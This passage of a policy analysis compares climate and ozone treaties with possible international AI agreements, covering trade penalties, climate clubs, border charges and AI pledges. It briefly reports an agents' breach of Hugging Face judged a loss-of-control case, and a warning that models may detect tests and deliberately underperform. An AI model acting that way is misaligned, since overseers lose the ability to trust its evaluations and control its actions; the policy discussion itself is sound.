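Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol contains the non-party measures, which restrict trade with states outside the agreement. The 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 4* gave parties a year from the protocol's entry into force to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties, with import bans on products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, to follow. The version now in force, also published by UNEP, bans exports to non-parties as well. Non-parties therefore could not trade CFCs with parties, and a chemical company could not escape the rules by moving its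 factory to a non-party and shipping the gas back.

Under the article, a state that accepts the original protocol but rejects a later amendment also counts as a non-party for the chemicals in that amendment. But members may trade with a non-party that can show it meets the limits, so the penalty falls on states that refuse to make the cuts.

The protocol gave developing states that used few CFCs ten extra years to comply. China and India still refused to join, because they expected to need cheap refrigeration and blamed rich countries for the ozone problem. In 1990 the parties set up a fund, paid for by rich states, to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Gallagher, in the *Houston Journal of International Law*, describes the fund as a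 way to encourage wide and effective participation.

Cheating on CFCs is also fairly easy to detect, because the gases mix into the atmosphere and stations around the world measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 was declining more slowly than it would have if everyone had complied. A year later a second group traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell back.

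### Trade penalties or self-interest

*Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) attributes the protocol's success largely to credible sanctions and well-designed enforcement. The earlier ten-state example shows how a trade penalty could have this effect. Each cut costs the state that makes it 3.5 and gives each of the ten states a benefit of 1, and without penalties the agreement settles at four members. Now suppose that members restrict trade with outsiders, which costs each outsider 0.4 per member.

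The penalty turns a collective-action problem into an assurance game, in which a state does better by joining only if enough others have joined. With four members, an outsider gets 4 minus a penalty of 1.6, or 2.4. It would get only 1.5 by joining, so it stays out. With seven members, an outsider gets 7 minus a penalty of 2.8, or 4.2, but would get 4.5 by joining. The eighth state therefore joins, and so do the ninth and tenth. Once all ten are in, leaving would reduce a state's payoff from 6.5 to 5.4.

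The Montreal Protocol gave states some assurance by requiring at least eleven ratifications, from states that accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, before it could enter into force. Most of the market had therefore joined before any ban began. Barrett says in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* that the Paris Agreement gives states no such assurance.

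The rival explanation is that the most important states wanted to cut ozone-depleting chemicals anyway. The US Environmental Protection Agency made these estimates in the late 1980s, in billions of 1985 dollars. Most of the benefits come from avoiding skin cancer deaths over more than a century.

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| All parties carry out the protocol | 3,575 | 21 |
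| The United States carries it out alone | 1,373 | 21 |

On these figures, the United States would have gained 65 times its costs by cutting CFCs even if no other state did. It had no reason to free-ride, and neither did other rich states with similar costs and many fair-skinned citizens. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that many states had cut their emissions before the limits took effect, and by more than the protocol required. Substitutes also turned out cheaper than industry had feared. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, expected to sell the replacements and came to support an international agreement.

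The matter is hard to settle from the record, because members rarely have to carry out a threat that works. China and India don't fit Barrett's reading well, since they stayed out when they faced only the trade bans and joined once funding was available. Both had large home markets and could make their own CFCs, so the bans probably mattered more to smaller economies that depended on exports, such as South Korea, which joined in 1992.

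A later case somewhat supports Barrett. The 2016 Kigali Amendment on HFCs bans trade in them with non-parties from 2033. The US Senate, which had opposed a Kyoto-style treaty, approved the amendment by 69 to 27 in 2022. American manufacturers lobbied for it, partly because they stood to lose export markets if the United States stayed out. But they also had replacements to sell, which gave them a reason to support the amendment even without the trade ban.

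The two explanations are compatible if they apply to different states. High benefits and cheap substitutes explain why the rich states cut ozone-depleting substances, while the trade bans and the fund are the best explanation for why nearly everyone else followed. This makes the protocol a less encouraging precedent for an AI treaty, because its trade penalties were never needed to bring in a great power that expected to lose by joining.

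The treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste also limit trade with non-parties. Shepherd (2014) pointed to them in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* and urged the Paris negotiators to consider similar limits, which they did not adopt. *Non-party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* suggests that a treaty on plastics should ban imports of plastic from non-parties outright.

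### Nordhaus's climate club

Nearly every kind of production emits carbon dioxide, so a Montreal-style trade ban would have to cover almost all trade. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a tariff instead. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price, which each could reach through a tax or tradable permits, and would charge a uniform tariff of a few per cent on all imports from non-members.

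Nordhaus tested this in a model with 15 regions, some of them single countries, such as the United States, China and India, and others groups, such as the EU. A region joins if doing so raises its own income, counting the cost of cutting emissions, the climate damage avoided and the effects of the tariffs. A coalition is stable only if no region, and no group of regions acting together, gains by changing sides. Nordhaus ran 44 combinations of four carbon prices (12.50, 25, 50 and 100 dollars a tonne) and eleven tariffs (every whole percentage from 0 to 10). These are some of the results:

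| Carbon price per tonne | Tariff on non-members | Regions in the club |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $12.50 or $25 | 2% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | about 3, never settling |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | about 4, never settling |

In one worked example, the other rich countries have formed a club with a 25-dollar carbon price, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Without tariffs, joining would cost it 8.2 billion dollars a year. If the club charged outsiders a 4% tariff, the United States would lose 8.6 billion a year outside the club and gain 35.5 billion inside. Most of that gain comes from the tariffs it would charge the remaining outsiders. Even if those brought in nothing, it would lose only 1.2 billion as a member, so joining would still be better.

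The club fails at 100 dollars because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with deeper cuts, while the tariff costs an outsider the same however much the club demands. Most regions choose to stay out and pay the tariff, and because so few have joined, few charge it. In the model, a club that included every region would cut emissions to 36% below the baseline at 50 dollars and 72% below it at 100 dollars, which are substantial cuts but would not end emissions. Nordhaus (2021), in *Dynamic climate clubs*, extended the analysis to several periods and concluded that deep cuts would need both the tariffs and rapid progress in clean technology.

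Nordhaus also used the 2015 model to simulate a coalition of Kyoto's original members with no tariff, and it fell apart in every simulation. IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014) quotes him as saying of Kyoto in a lecture, "There were no penalties for dropping out."

### Retaliation, trade law and fairness

The model makes the strong assumption that outsiders accept the tariff without retaliating. When the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods in April 2025, China responded within days, and both countries' rates passed 100% before they backed down. A climate tariff might provoke less anger. But retaliation would take away much of what members earn from the scheme, and that income makes the penalty cheap for them to impose.

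Trade law is an obstacle too. The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally require a member to treat imports from all other members alike, with exceptions that include some environmental measures. A tariff on all of a country's goods, including those whose production emits very little, would be hard to fit into an exception. Nordhaus thinks it would be a mistake to try, and proposes amending the rules to allow the tariff and prohibit retaliation. But the amendment would need broad support among WTO members, including many that expected to face the tariff.

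Poor states could object that they did little to cause the warming and can least afford a tariff. Nordhaus would exempt them until they reach middle income, but this would not help countries such as South Africa, which burns a lot of coal and loses whether it joins or stays out. It joined in only 45% of the combinations with a tariff, compared with 83% for the EU. The Montreal Protocol addressed poor states' objection by giving them money. Nordhaus rules out payments between members, arguing that a majority could always propose a new split that favoured itself and so break up the club. The ozone fund has operated since the early 1990s without this happening, which suggests that the worry is overdone, at least where the sums are small.

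Nordhaus doesn't present the club as a finished proposal and warns that linking climate policy to trade could damage an open trading system that took decades to build.

### Europe's border charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) already taxes some imports based on the emissions from making them. Its full phase began on 1 January 2026, after two years in which importers only had to report emissions. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for these emissions at about the price European producers pay for their own permits, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. The charge will rise in stages until 2034, as European producers lose their free permits.

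Nordhaus's club would penalise a country for staying out, whereas CBAM charges for the emissions behind a particular shipment. A clean steel mill in a country that has left the Paris Agreement pays less than a dirty one in a country that has stayed. Nordhaus expected charges like this to attract few members, because most emissions come from things that countries don't export. The United States, for example, exported less than 1% of the electricity it generated, so a carbon duty would have barely affected its coal-fired power stations.

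CBAM may still encourage governments to price carbon, because their treasuries would then collect money that would otherwise go to Europe. Türkiye passed a law in 2025 to set up a carbon market, and China extended its own to steel, cement and aluminium the same year. Both had reasons other than CBAM, and neither has a carbon price near Europe's.

### The climate terms of the EU-Australia deal

A trade agreement can also penalise a state for abandoning a treaty it has already joined. Hoffmeister and Siemer describe how the European Commission decided in 2022 to make respect for the Paris Agreement an essential element of EU trade deals, so that the EU could respond to a breach with trade sanctions. The EU included such terms in its agreement with New Zealand and then in one with Australia, on which negotiations ended in March 2026.

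Article 18.6 of the Australian deal, in *Trade and Sustainable Development* (2026) from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), sets two duties. Each side must "effectively implement" the Paris Agreement, including its own national pledge, and must refrain from anything that "materially defeats the object and purpose" of that agreement. Either side can take a dispute about these duties to a panel, whose rulings are binding. But under the rules in DFAT's *Dispute Settlement*, only a breach of the second duty can lead to the loss of trade benefits. The panel must first have found a breach, the offender must have failed to put it right, and the benefits withdrawn may not exceed the harm done.

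Australia would therefore probably not lose any trade by missing a target, but it might by leaving the Paris Agreement. The deal's article on other environmental treaties applies only to those "to which it is a party". The article on Paris has no such condition, so a government could not easily argue that withdrawing ended the duty.

This became a political dispute in Australia that November. Matt Canavan, leader of the National Party, called the deal "a sneaky backdoor" to net zero, according to Hannam (2026), in *Canavan "cannot have it both ways" on net zero and free trade*. Ted O'Brien, foreign affairs spokesman for the conservative opposition, the Coalition, objected that it "locks Australia in" to its Paris commitments through a legally binding agreement. Melissa Conley Tyler replied in the Lowy Institute's *Coalition’s climate backsliding sells the young short* that the Paris Agreement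 is already as binding as any trade treaty, so the objection makes sense only for a government that doubts this or plans to leave. But Andrew McLachlan, a Coalition senator, said the terms merely honour existing commitments, as the terms of the 2021 trade deal with Britain do.

Australia already has these obligations, as Conley Tyler says, but O'Brien is right that the European deal changes something. DFAT's *Benefits for trade, environment and climate* (2026) describes its terms as Australia's first binding commitment in a trade agreement to carry out its Paris obligations, whereas the British deal affirms the two countries' climate commitments. Another party could now respond to a serious breach. But O'Brien went too far in warning that businesses could pay a penalty if Australia missed its emissions targets.

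On 1 December the Greens gave the Australian government the Senate votes it needed for its trade deal with the EU. The Point's *Greens clear path for Australia-EU trade deal, backing climate provisions* (2026) reports that ratification is expected in 2027, and quotes the party's trade spokesperson, Sarah Hanson-Young, as saying that the deal "gives real teeth to the Paris Agreement". How strongly it enforces that agreement depends on how much Australia would lose if the EU withdrew the trade benefits. Nearly 98% of Australia's goods exports to the EU would enter duty-free, but its farmers expect little benefit. Beef Central's *Greens back Australia-EU Free Trade Agreement's ratification* (2026) reports that the red meat industry wanted access for at least 50,000 tonnes of beef and got 30,600. Beef producers would lose little if the EU took that quota away.

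### What an AI agreement could withhold

An AI agreement with non-party measures would need something that outsiders want and members control. There are several candidates.

| What members could withhold | Who controls it | How an outsider might cope |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | American designers, led by Nvidia; TSMC in Taiwan, which makes most of them; ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines; South Korean memory producers | Smuggle, stockpile or make its own |
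| Cloud computing | Mostly Amazon, Microsoft and Google; Alibaba and Huawei in China | Build data centres, if it can get chips |
| Customers | The EU, the United States, China, India and other large markets | Sell elsewhere or at home |
| The best AI models | A few American and Chinese developers | Use models with published weights |

Restrictions on chip sales are the closest AI equivalent to the Montreal Protocol's trade bans. A 3% tariff on an outsider's wine would only punish it, but denying it advanced chips would also make dangerous AI harder for it to build. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and some draft AI treaties include chip controls. But the American restrictions are not a non-party measure, because a penalty gives a state a reason to join a treaty only if joining ends the penalty, and China could not have these restrictions lifted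 that way.

Once chemists had found replacements for CFCs, it became cheaper for states to give up CFCs and easier for them to keep to the treaty. Substitutes for embargoed chips would have the opposite effect, because a state that develops its own advanced chips can ignore the embargo. The embargo also gives states a strong reason to develop them, so the penalty might work for only a few years.

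An even greater difficulty is that the two states whose restraint matters most would be hard to penalise. The United States holds much of what is in the table, and China can replace more of it than any other outsider. If the United States stayed out, members could in principle deny it Dutch machines, Taiwanese chips, Korean memory and European customers. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and European companies depend on American cloud services. The penalties would therefore hurt the states that imposed them, which is the problem Nordhaus chose tariffs to avoid.

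Nordhaus's results at 100 dollars also suggest how much such penalties could achieve. Losing access to the European market might persuade a state to accept safety tests and incident reports. It would hardly persuade a government to stop training frontier AI if it expected a decisive military advantage from continuing. In the earlier two-column table, a state that puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% gains 3 by racing, so the penalty has to exceed 3. If the state values winning at 50 instead of 5, the penalty has to exceed 48.

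### The cost of leaving

In a 2026 online discussion among people working on AI safety, an essayist who had compared climate and AI governance recommended that any international AI framework penalize states that leave. The essayist argued that Paris failed partly because states could leave without penalty, while Montreal had trade measures against states outside it. An AI treaty could similarly penalize opting out through conditions on market access or rules on liability.

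The contrast with Montreal is sound, but the lack of an exit penalty only partly explains the weakness of Paris. If it were the main problem, more governments than the American one would have left. The others have stayed because membership requires little of them, and an exit penalty would not have made their pledges stronger. Kyoto is a better example of the exit problem, since its targets were demanding enough for Canada to leave over them.

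Penalties for leaving a treaty can also discourage states from joining. O'Brien complained that the European deal would constrain future Australian governments, and a government unsure how useful AI will be in ten years has more reason to worry about this than one agreeing to cut emissions. If a treaty penalises only states that leave, a cautious state can avoid the risk by never signing. Under the Montreal Protocol, a state cannot avoid the trade bans this way, because they apply to every state outside the protocol.

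## Proposals for an AI version of the Paris Agreement

In *What AI Governance Demands* (2026), Ana Palacio, Spain's foreign minister from 2002 to 2004, proposes an "AI Paris Agreement" with political bodies that could punish a government for ignoring its commitments. The original Paris Agreement rules out such punishment. Other writers have borrowed more cautiously from the climate treaties, including one who would start by copying only the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

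### Palacio's mixture of Paris and nuclear control

Palacio argues that AI is advancing much faster than laws, schools and public administrations can adapt. She wants a framework broader than national regulation and more flexible than a classic treaty. It would keep the Paris Agreement's voluntary commitments, regular updates, reliable measurement, broad participation and peer pressure among members. It would also borrow testing, limits and verification from nuclear non-proliferation treaties, because she considers them necessary where political trust is weak.

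The table compares the main elements of her proposal with their nearest equivalents in the Paris Agreement and in nuclear control, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects states' nuclear sites.

| Palacio's element | Paris Agreement | Nuclear control |
|---|---|---|
| Common definitions of frontier models | Agreed list of greenhouse gases | Agreed categories of nuclear material |
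| Thresholds for closer scrutiny | None | Amounts of uranium or plutonium that could make a bomb |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Regular emissions reports | Duty to notify other states of accidents |
| Shared evaluation standards | Agreed methods for estimating emissions | Agreed methods for measuring material |
| Protection of model weights | None | Rules on guarding material against theft |
| Rules for use in sensitive sectors | None | Ban on diverting civilian material to weapons |
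| Independent testing of dangerous systems | Expert review of governments' own reports | IAEA inspections |
| Political bodies that can impose consequences | None | Referral to the UN Security Council |

Half of the proposed agreement's provisions have no equivalent in the Paris Agreement, so it is closer to nuclear control than its name suggests. Like Paris, it would have wide membership and rules that change over time, with technical bodies reviewing and tightening them as AI changes. Both states and companies would have duties. A simple tool for a low-risk job would need little oversight, while a frontier model that could affect biological design or military operations would face strict requirements and, in extreme cases, intervention.

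Palacio wants nearly everyone to join, and warns against presenting the agreement as a European project, an American instrument or an alliance against China. But she doesn't say what the consequences would be, who would vote for them or what a state would lose by leaving. In nuclear control, the IAEA's board can report an offender to the Security Council, which votes on penalties, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also lets those five states keep their nuclear weapons and exempts them from the inspections it requires of every other member. An AI agreement with similar terms would exempt the countries that have the most to inspect.

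Most researchers who have considered an IAEA for AI share such doubts. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of their work, finds that most of them stress profound differences between the two fields, including the speed of AI development and the large role of private actors. Palacio herself concedes much of this, writing that AI is more diffuse than nuclear technology, that its output is hard to verify, and that capabilities spread easily once they exist as software.

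She responds to the objection that her rules would stifle innovation by saying that nobody would board an aircraft or take a new drug if safety depended only on the manufacturer's goodwill. This is a good answer to companies but a weaker one to governments, because a country may fear that limits on AI would make it lose a war, and it has no such fear about safety certificates for airliners.

### Doubts, and lessons from the climate conferences

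The Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, last updated in February 2025, is less enthusiastic than its title suggests. It credits Paris with attracting states that Kyoto's collectively negotiated targets had put off. But it also describes how pressure between members can fail, because a government may keep quiet about another's broken promise to avoid drawing attention to its own. If that is right, Palacio's agreement could not rely much on mutual pressure and would depend mostly on the unspecified consequences to make members comply.

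The Harvard International Review article questions whether the United States and China are as willing to restrain themselves over AI as over emissions. Many Americans believe that regulation would help Chinese firms, while China would rather write global rules than sign Western ones. Poorer countries worry that limits on AI would stop them from catching up. According to the article, most experts who compare climate with AI therefore prefer a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, to a treaty. The article still argues that a wide agreement would be valuable as a symbol that diplomacy is possible, and notes that the United States and China have backed UN resolutions on AI together. Barrett's models suggest that an agreement with such wide membership may achieve little beyond this symbolic value.

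*Towards A Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From The Paris Agreement* (2026) starts from the premise that imposing goals on states doesn't increase participation and that letting them choose freely doesn't produce results. As a middle way, it proposes a Paris-style agreement with a separate layer for each domain. States would phase in these layers, with technical help and allowances for developing countries. Governments that could never agree about weapons might then agree about medical software. However, a frontier model is hard to assign to one domain, because the same model can summarise a patient's records and look for flaws in the hospital's network.

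In *After Paris* (2025), written a few days after a summit on AI in Paris, the policy analyst Jared Perlo draws lessons from the yearly climate conferences. In reply to people who would wait until experts agree about AI, Perlo observes that governments were already pushing for binding climate commitments at the first conference, in Berlin in 1995, years before the scientific consensus on human responsibility for warming became very strong. On ratification, Perlo notes that the Kyoto Protocol's negotiators exempted China and were too optimistic about what American politicians would then accept.

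It took 21 conferences to produce the Paris Agreement, and Perlo doesn't think governments will have that long to agree on AI. Perlo argues that they should start discussing binding rules now, and could draft a text to have ready for when severe risks become concrete. Starting early is not enough, since by Perlo's account early action on climate led to Kyoto, which failed. But preparing a text in advance has a good precedent. Governments adopted a convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986. They could work that fast partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on the subject the year before.

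### An IPCC for AI

Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, proposes to start with the science. Stéphane Chatonsky, a company director who invests in Australian AI firms, argues that climate change has "legibility", meaning that people can measure it with thermometers, satellites and ice cores and have a settled vocabulary for what to do about it, while AI has no such measurements or vocabulary. The essay calls for an Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the UN would sponsor but no laboratory or single government would control. The panel would publish an assessment about every six months, build shared facilities for evaluating AI models, agree on definitions of dangerous capability, protect researchers who report problems and have a formal channel to policymakers. Chatonsky expects the AI powers and the laboratories to resist, and replies that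 building the IPCC was hard too.

When this essay appeared in June 2026, two such bodies were already at work. Thirty countries had commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit in Britain in 2023, and a team of 96 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first edition in January 2025. The UN General Assembly had also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which published a preliminary report in July. Bengio is one of its two chairs.

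| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | Chatonsky's panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reports | Every six or seven years | January 2025, February 2026 | Yearly; first due in 2027 | About every six months |
| Shorter reports | Special reports | Key updates | Thematic briefs | None proposed |
| Role of governments | Help set the questions, review drafts, approve summaries | Commissioned it | Appointed the members, but don't approve findings | No single government in control |

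The UN panel has shown that it can work fast. On 21 September it released a brief on that summer's breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel released a second brief in November. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the panel's advice that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models.

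The briefs are quick to produce, but they get less scientific scrutiny than the panel's full reports, Tony Oweke explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Governments also take no part in writing the briefs. The developing countries wanted governments to have some administrative link to the panel, but richer countries opposed anything that might let governments influence it, although four of its forty members work mainly for large American technology companies.

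There are good arguments both for and against having governments approve an AI panel's findings. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Murray, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, notes that the IPCC's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. An AI panel that worked the same way would face similar pressure from developers and their home states. But a government that has approved a sentence about climate science can't easily dismiss it in the next negotiation. No government has approved the UN panel's findings in this way. The United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel, while 117 states, including China and Russia, voted in favour (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). The United States also withheld its support from the second International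 AI Safety Report.

Chatonsky's panel would also do more than either existing body. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, companies still design most safety evaluations themselves, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Agreeing on definitions will also take time. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects to the UN panel's definition of AI because it leaves out the people who design and train the systems.

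The UN panel has not yet settled governments' disagreement about the odds of a catastrophe. In its September brief, the panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety either. A government that puts the odds at 2% could read the brief and keep that estimate.

### A national AI pledge, worked through

Halvia, a hypothetical state, has one AI developer close to the frontier, two smaller ones and several large data centres. In 2027 it joins an AI agreement copied from the Paris Agreement and must submit a pledge for 2032. The most direct equivalent of a climate pledge would be a promise to reduce the risk from Halvia's AI to 30% below its 2027 level.

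Nobody could say what the 2027 level was. Jackson and colleagues explain that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, can indicate whether a capability exists but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Experts haven't agreed on how to model the path from a capability to a disaster, and two groups that model the same scenario differently may be unable to compare their results. They also can't check their models against past catastrophes, as insurers check theirs against flood records.

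Halvia's officials therefore pledge things they can count. They borrow a phrase from Article 4 of the Paris Agreement, under which a state pledges what it "intends to achieve". *The structure of the climate debate* (2016) reads the word "intends" as making the promise aspirational. Their text might read:

*Halvia intends to achieve the following by 2032. An independent laboratory will test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations before its release. Developers will report serious incidents within 15 days and guard the weights of these models to an agreed standard. The government will spend 5% of its AI research budget on safety.*

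The figure of 10²⁶ is a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the advantages of such thresholds: compute can be measured with established methods, developers can estimate it before they train a model, and data centre operators may be able to verify it. Researchers disagree about whether compute is a good guide to risk. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some favour compute thresholds, some reject them and others would combine them with more direct measures of risk.

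Suppose a country called Halvia sends its first progress report in 2029. Its developers have trained two models above the threshold, and the laboratory has tested both. The developers have reported eleven serious incidents, up from four the year before. The rise could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that developers have become more honest. Emissions inventories don't have this problem, because higher emissions are always worse for the climate.

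The reviewers can confirm that the tests took place, but the results may mislead them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that AI models may recognise when they are being tested and deliberately do worse in tests of dangerous capabilities. Similarly, Volkswagen's software detected when a diesel car was in a laboratory test and reduced its nitrogen oxide emissions to the legal limit only during the test.

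A treaty modelled on the Paris Agreement would also take stock of all its members' pledges. Suppose one country promised to license exports of chips and another promised to keep AI out of its nuclear command. Both promises might be useful, but nobody could add them up. UNEP could put the shortfall in climate pledges at 16 billion tonnes, but an AI stocktake would have no total from which to calculate a shortfall, so it couldn't use one to shame members.

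The five-yearly review in 2032 goes worse because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose the amount needed halves every year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2027 then takes about 3 × 10²⁴ in 2032, so Halvia's developers can release one without any test. The government offers to lower its threshold to 10²⁵. That is still about three times too high to cover a model as capable as those the old threshold covered in 2027, even though it looks ten times stricter and seems to satisfy the rule that each pledge must be a "progression" on the last.

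Developers have other ways to stay below a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning (further training an existing model for a particular purpose) typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train the original. A developer can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that none imposes duties based on this computation.

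Halvia could regulate capability directly instead, but tests go out of date too. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The UN panel also cites a study which found that the length of the software tasks that leading AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. If that trend continued for five years, the length would grow from one hour in 2027 to at least 380 hours in 2032, or more than two months of a person's work. This extrapolation shouldn't be taken literally, but a test chosen in 2027 would probably be of little use to Halvia's officials by 2032.

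A relative definition avoids some of these problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts an AI system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of benchmarks, so its threshold never needs updating. But the rules stop covering a model once its rivals are far enough ahead, even though it can do as much damage as before.

Suppose Halvia's leading developer releases an untested model that it trained on rented servers abroad. Halvia denies responsibility because the training happened elsewhere, and the host country denies it because the company is Halvian. Climate accounting settles most such disputes by counting emissions where they occur, but the AI agreement would need its own rule. A committee with the same powers as the Paris Agreement's could not act on the missing test anyway, because Halvia has submitted its pledge and reports on time. Palacio's political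 bodies could act, because whether a laboratory tested a model has a yes-or-no answer.

An AI pledge can work as a list of duties that inspectors check one by one. But without a common unit, nobody can tell from it whether a state is doing its share or whether the world is doing enough, and tightening pledges every five years loses most of its meaning.

Supporters can reply that people also had to construct the common unit for greenhouse gas emissions. A tonne of methane counts as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide only because governments agreed to compare the two gases over a century; over twenty years it would count as more than 80. Governments have also negotiated nuclear treaties without having to calculate the risk of war. The last one between the United States and Russia limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Palacio's common definitions and shared evaluation standards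 are meant to provide something similar for AI.

According to Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common limits to capability and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Fauchet supports the idea but asks how anyone would measure the limits, and expects any standard to need revising within a year or two.

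### How far climate resembles AI

Climate and AI differ in more than the lack of a unit, and some of the other differences would help an AI agreement.

| | Climate | Frontier AI | Effect on an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | No agreed unit | Harder |
| Speed | Decades | Months | Harder |
| Number of actors | Many large emitters | Two leading states and a few companies | Easier at the frontier |
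| Secrecy | Fuel use leaves records | Software is hard to observe, large data centres less so | Harder |
| Military value | Small | Possibly decisive | Much harder |
| Reversibility | Damage builds up slowly | A catastrophe could be final | Mixed |
| Gains from defecting | Cheaper energy | A lead over rivals, unless disaster comes first | Depends on the danger |

An agreement to pause AI development can become harder to enforce over time, even while everyone is keeping it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two AI powers, one of them six months behind the other. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later can advance faster. The weaker country would need 12 months to reach the level at which its rival had stopped if it began cheating at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it began two years later. The rival therefore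 has less and less time to notice and respond, so deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The inputs are illustrative, so the exact dates mean little, but an agreement with a review every five years would have failed before its first review in both workable cases. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe favoured updating risk models after important events, such as the release of a much more capable model, and an AI agreement could time its reviews the same way. It could also copy the Montreal Protocol, whose members can tighten limits by a two-thirds vote.

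The small number of actors is what most favours an AI treaty. China and the United States together emit about two-fifths of the world's greenhouse gases, but in 2025 they had 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Institutions in the two countries also produced 94 of that year's 107 notable models. Several steps in making advanced chips each depend on a single company with at least 80% of the world market. An agreement on training frontier models could therefore start with very few signatories.

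*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI involves more diverse actors than climate does. Both descriptions can be right, because they apply to different activities. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) observes that building a frontier model is very expensive, while copying or deploying existing capabilities is much cheaper and getting cheaper still. A treaty on large training runs would therefore deal with a handful of companies, but one on the use of AI would have to deal with almost everyone. Companies also matter more than in climate policy, since private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. This is a good reason for Palacio to give them duties of their own.

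Perlo names national security as one of the main points on which the comparison with the climate conferences fails. Governments could leave armed forces largely out of climate reporting without ruining the Paris Agreement, because they account for only a few per cent of emissions. An AI agreement that left them out might miss the most dangerous systems. But including them would mean opening military laboratories to rivals, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* says it would be extremely difficult to restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI.

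Fauchet is more hopeful, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although several have them. That record is encouraging about countries' restraint in using a weapon, but less so about their restraint in building one, since the number of nuclear-armed states has grown from one to nine over the same period.

Climate diplomats could learn from Kyoto's failure, and a country that misses a target can make deeper cuts later. Chatonsky argues that losing control of AI would be irreversible in a stronger sense than even severe climate change, in which case an AI treaty might get no second attempt. But restraint is easier to reverse in AI than in climate policy. A developer that pauses keeps its chips and most of its staff, so a government risks less by trying a pause than by closing its coal mines. For the same reason, its rivals will worry about how quickly it could restart.

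A state that breaks an AI agreement might gain a lead that others can't close, and as Fauchet puts it, "Voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them." The four proposals address this temptation to defect to different degrees. Palacio would punish defectors but does not specify the penalty, and Perlo calls for enforceable rules but drafts none. The *Harvard International Review* mostly hopes that cooperation will be possible. Chatonsky's panel could not penalise anyone, but it might persuade governments that winning the race would be worth less than they think.

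## Framework conventions on AI: the 2024 CIGI proposal and the Council of Europe treaty

Governments could agree on aims and institutions for AI before they agree on any limits, as they did for the climate in 1992. Two texts from 2024 take this approach. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, proposed a framework convention on the benefits and dangers of advanced AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened a framework convention on AI and human rights for signature. This convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, though it has not yet entered into force.

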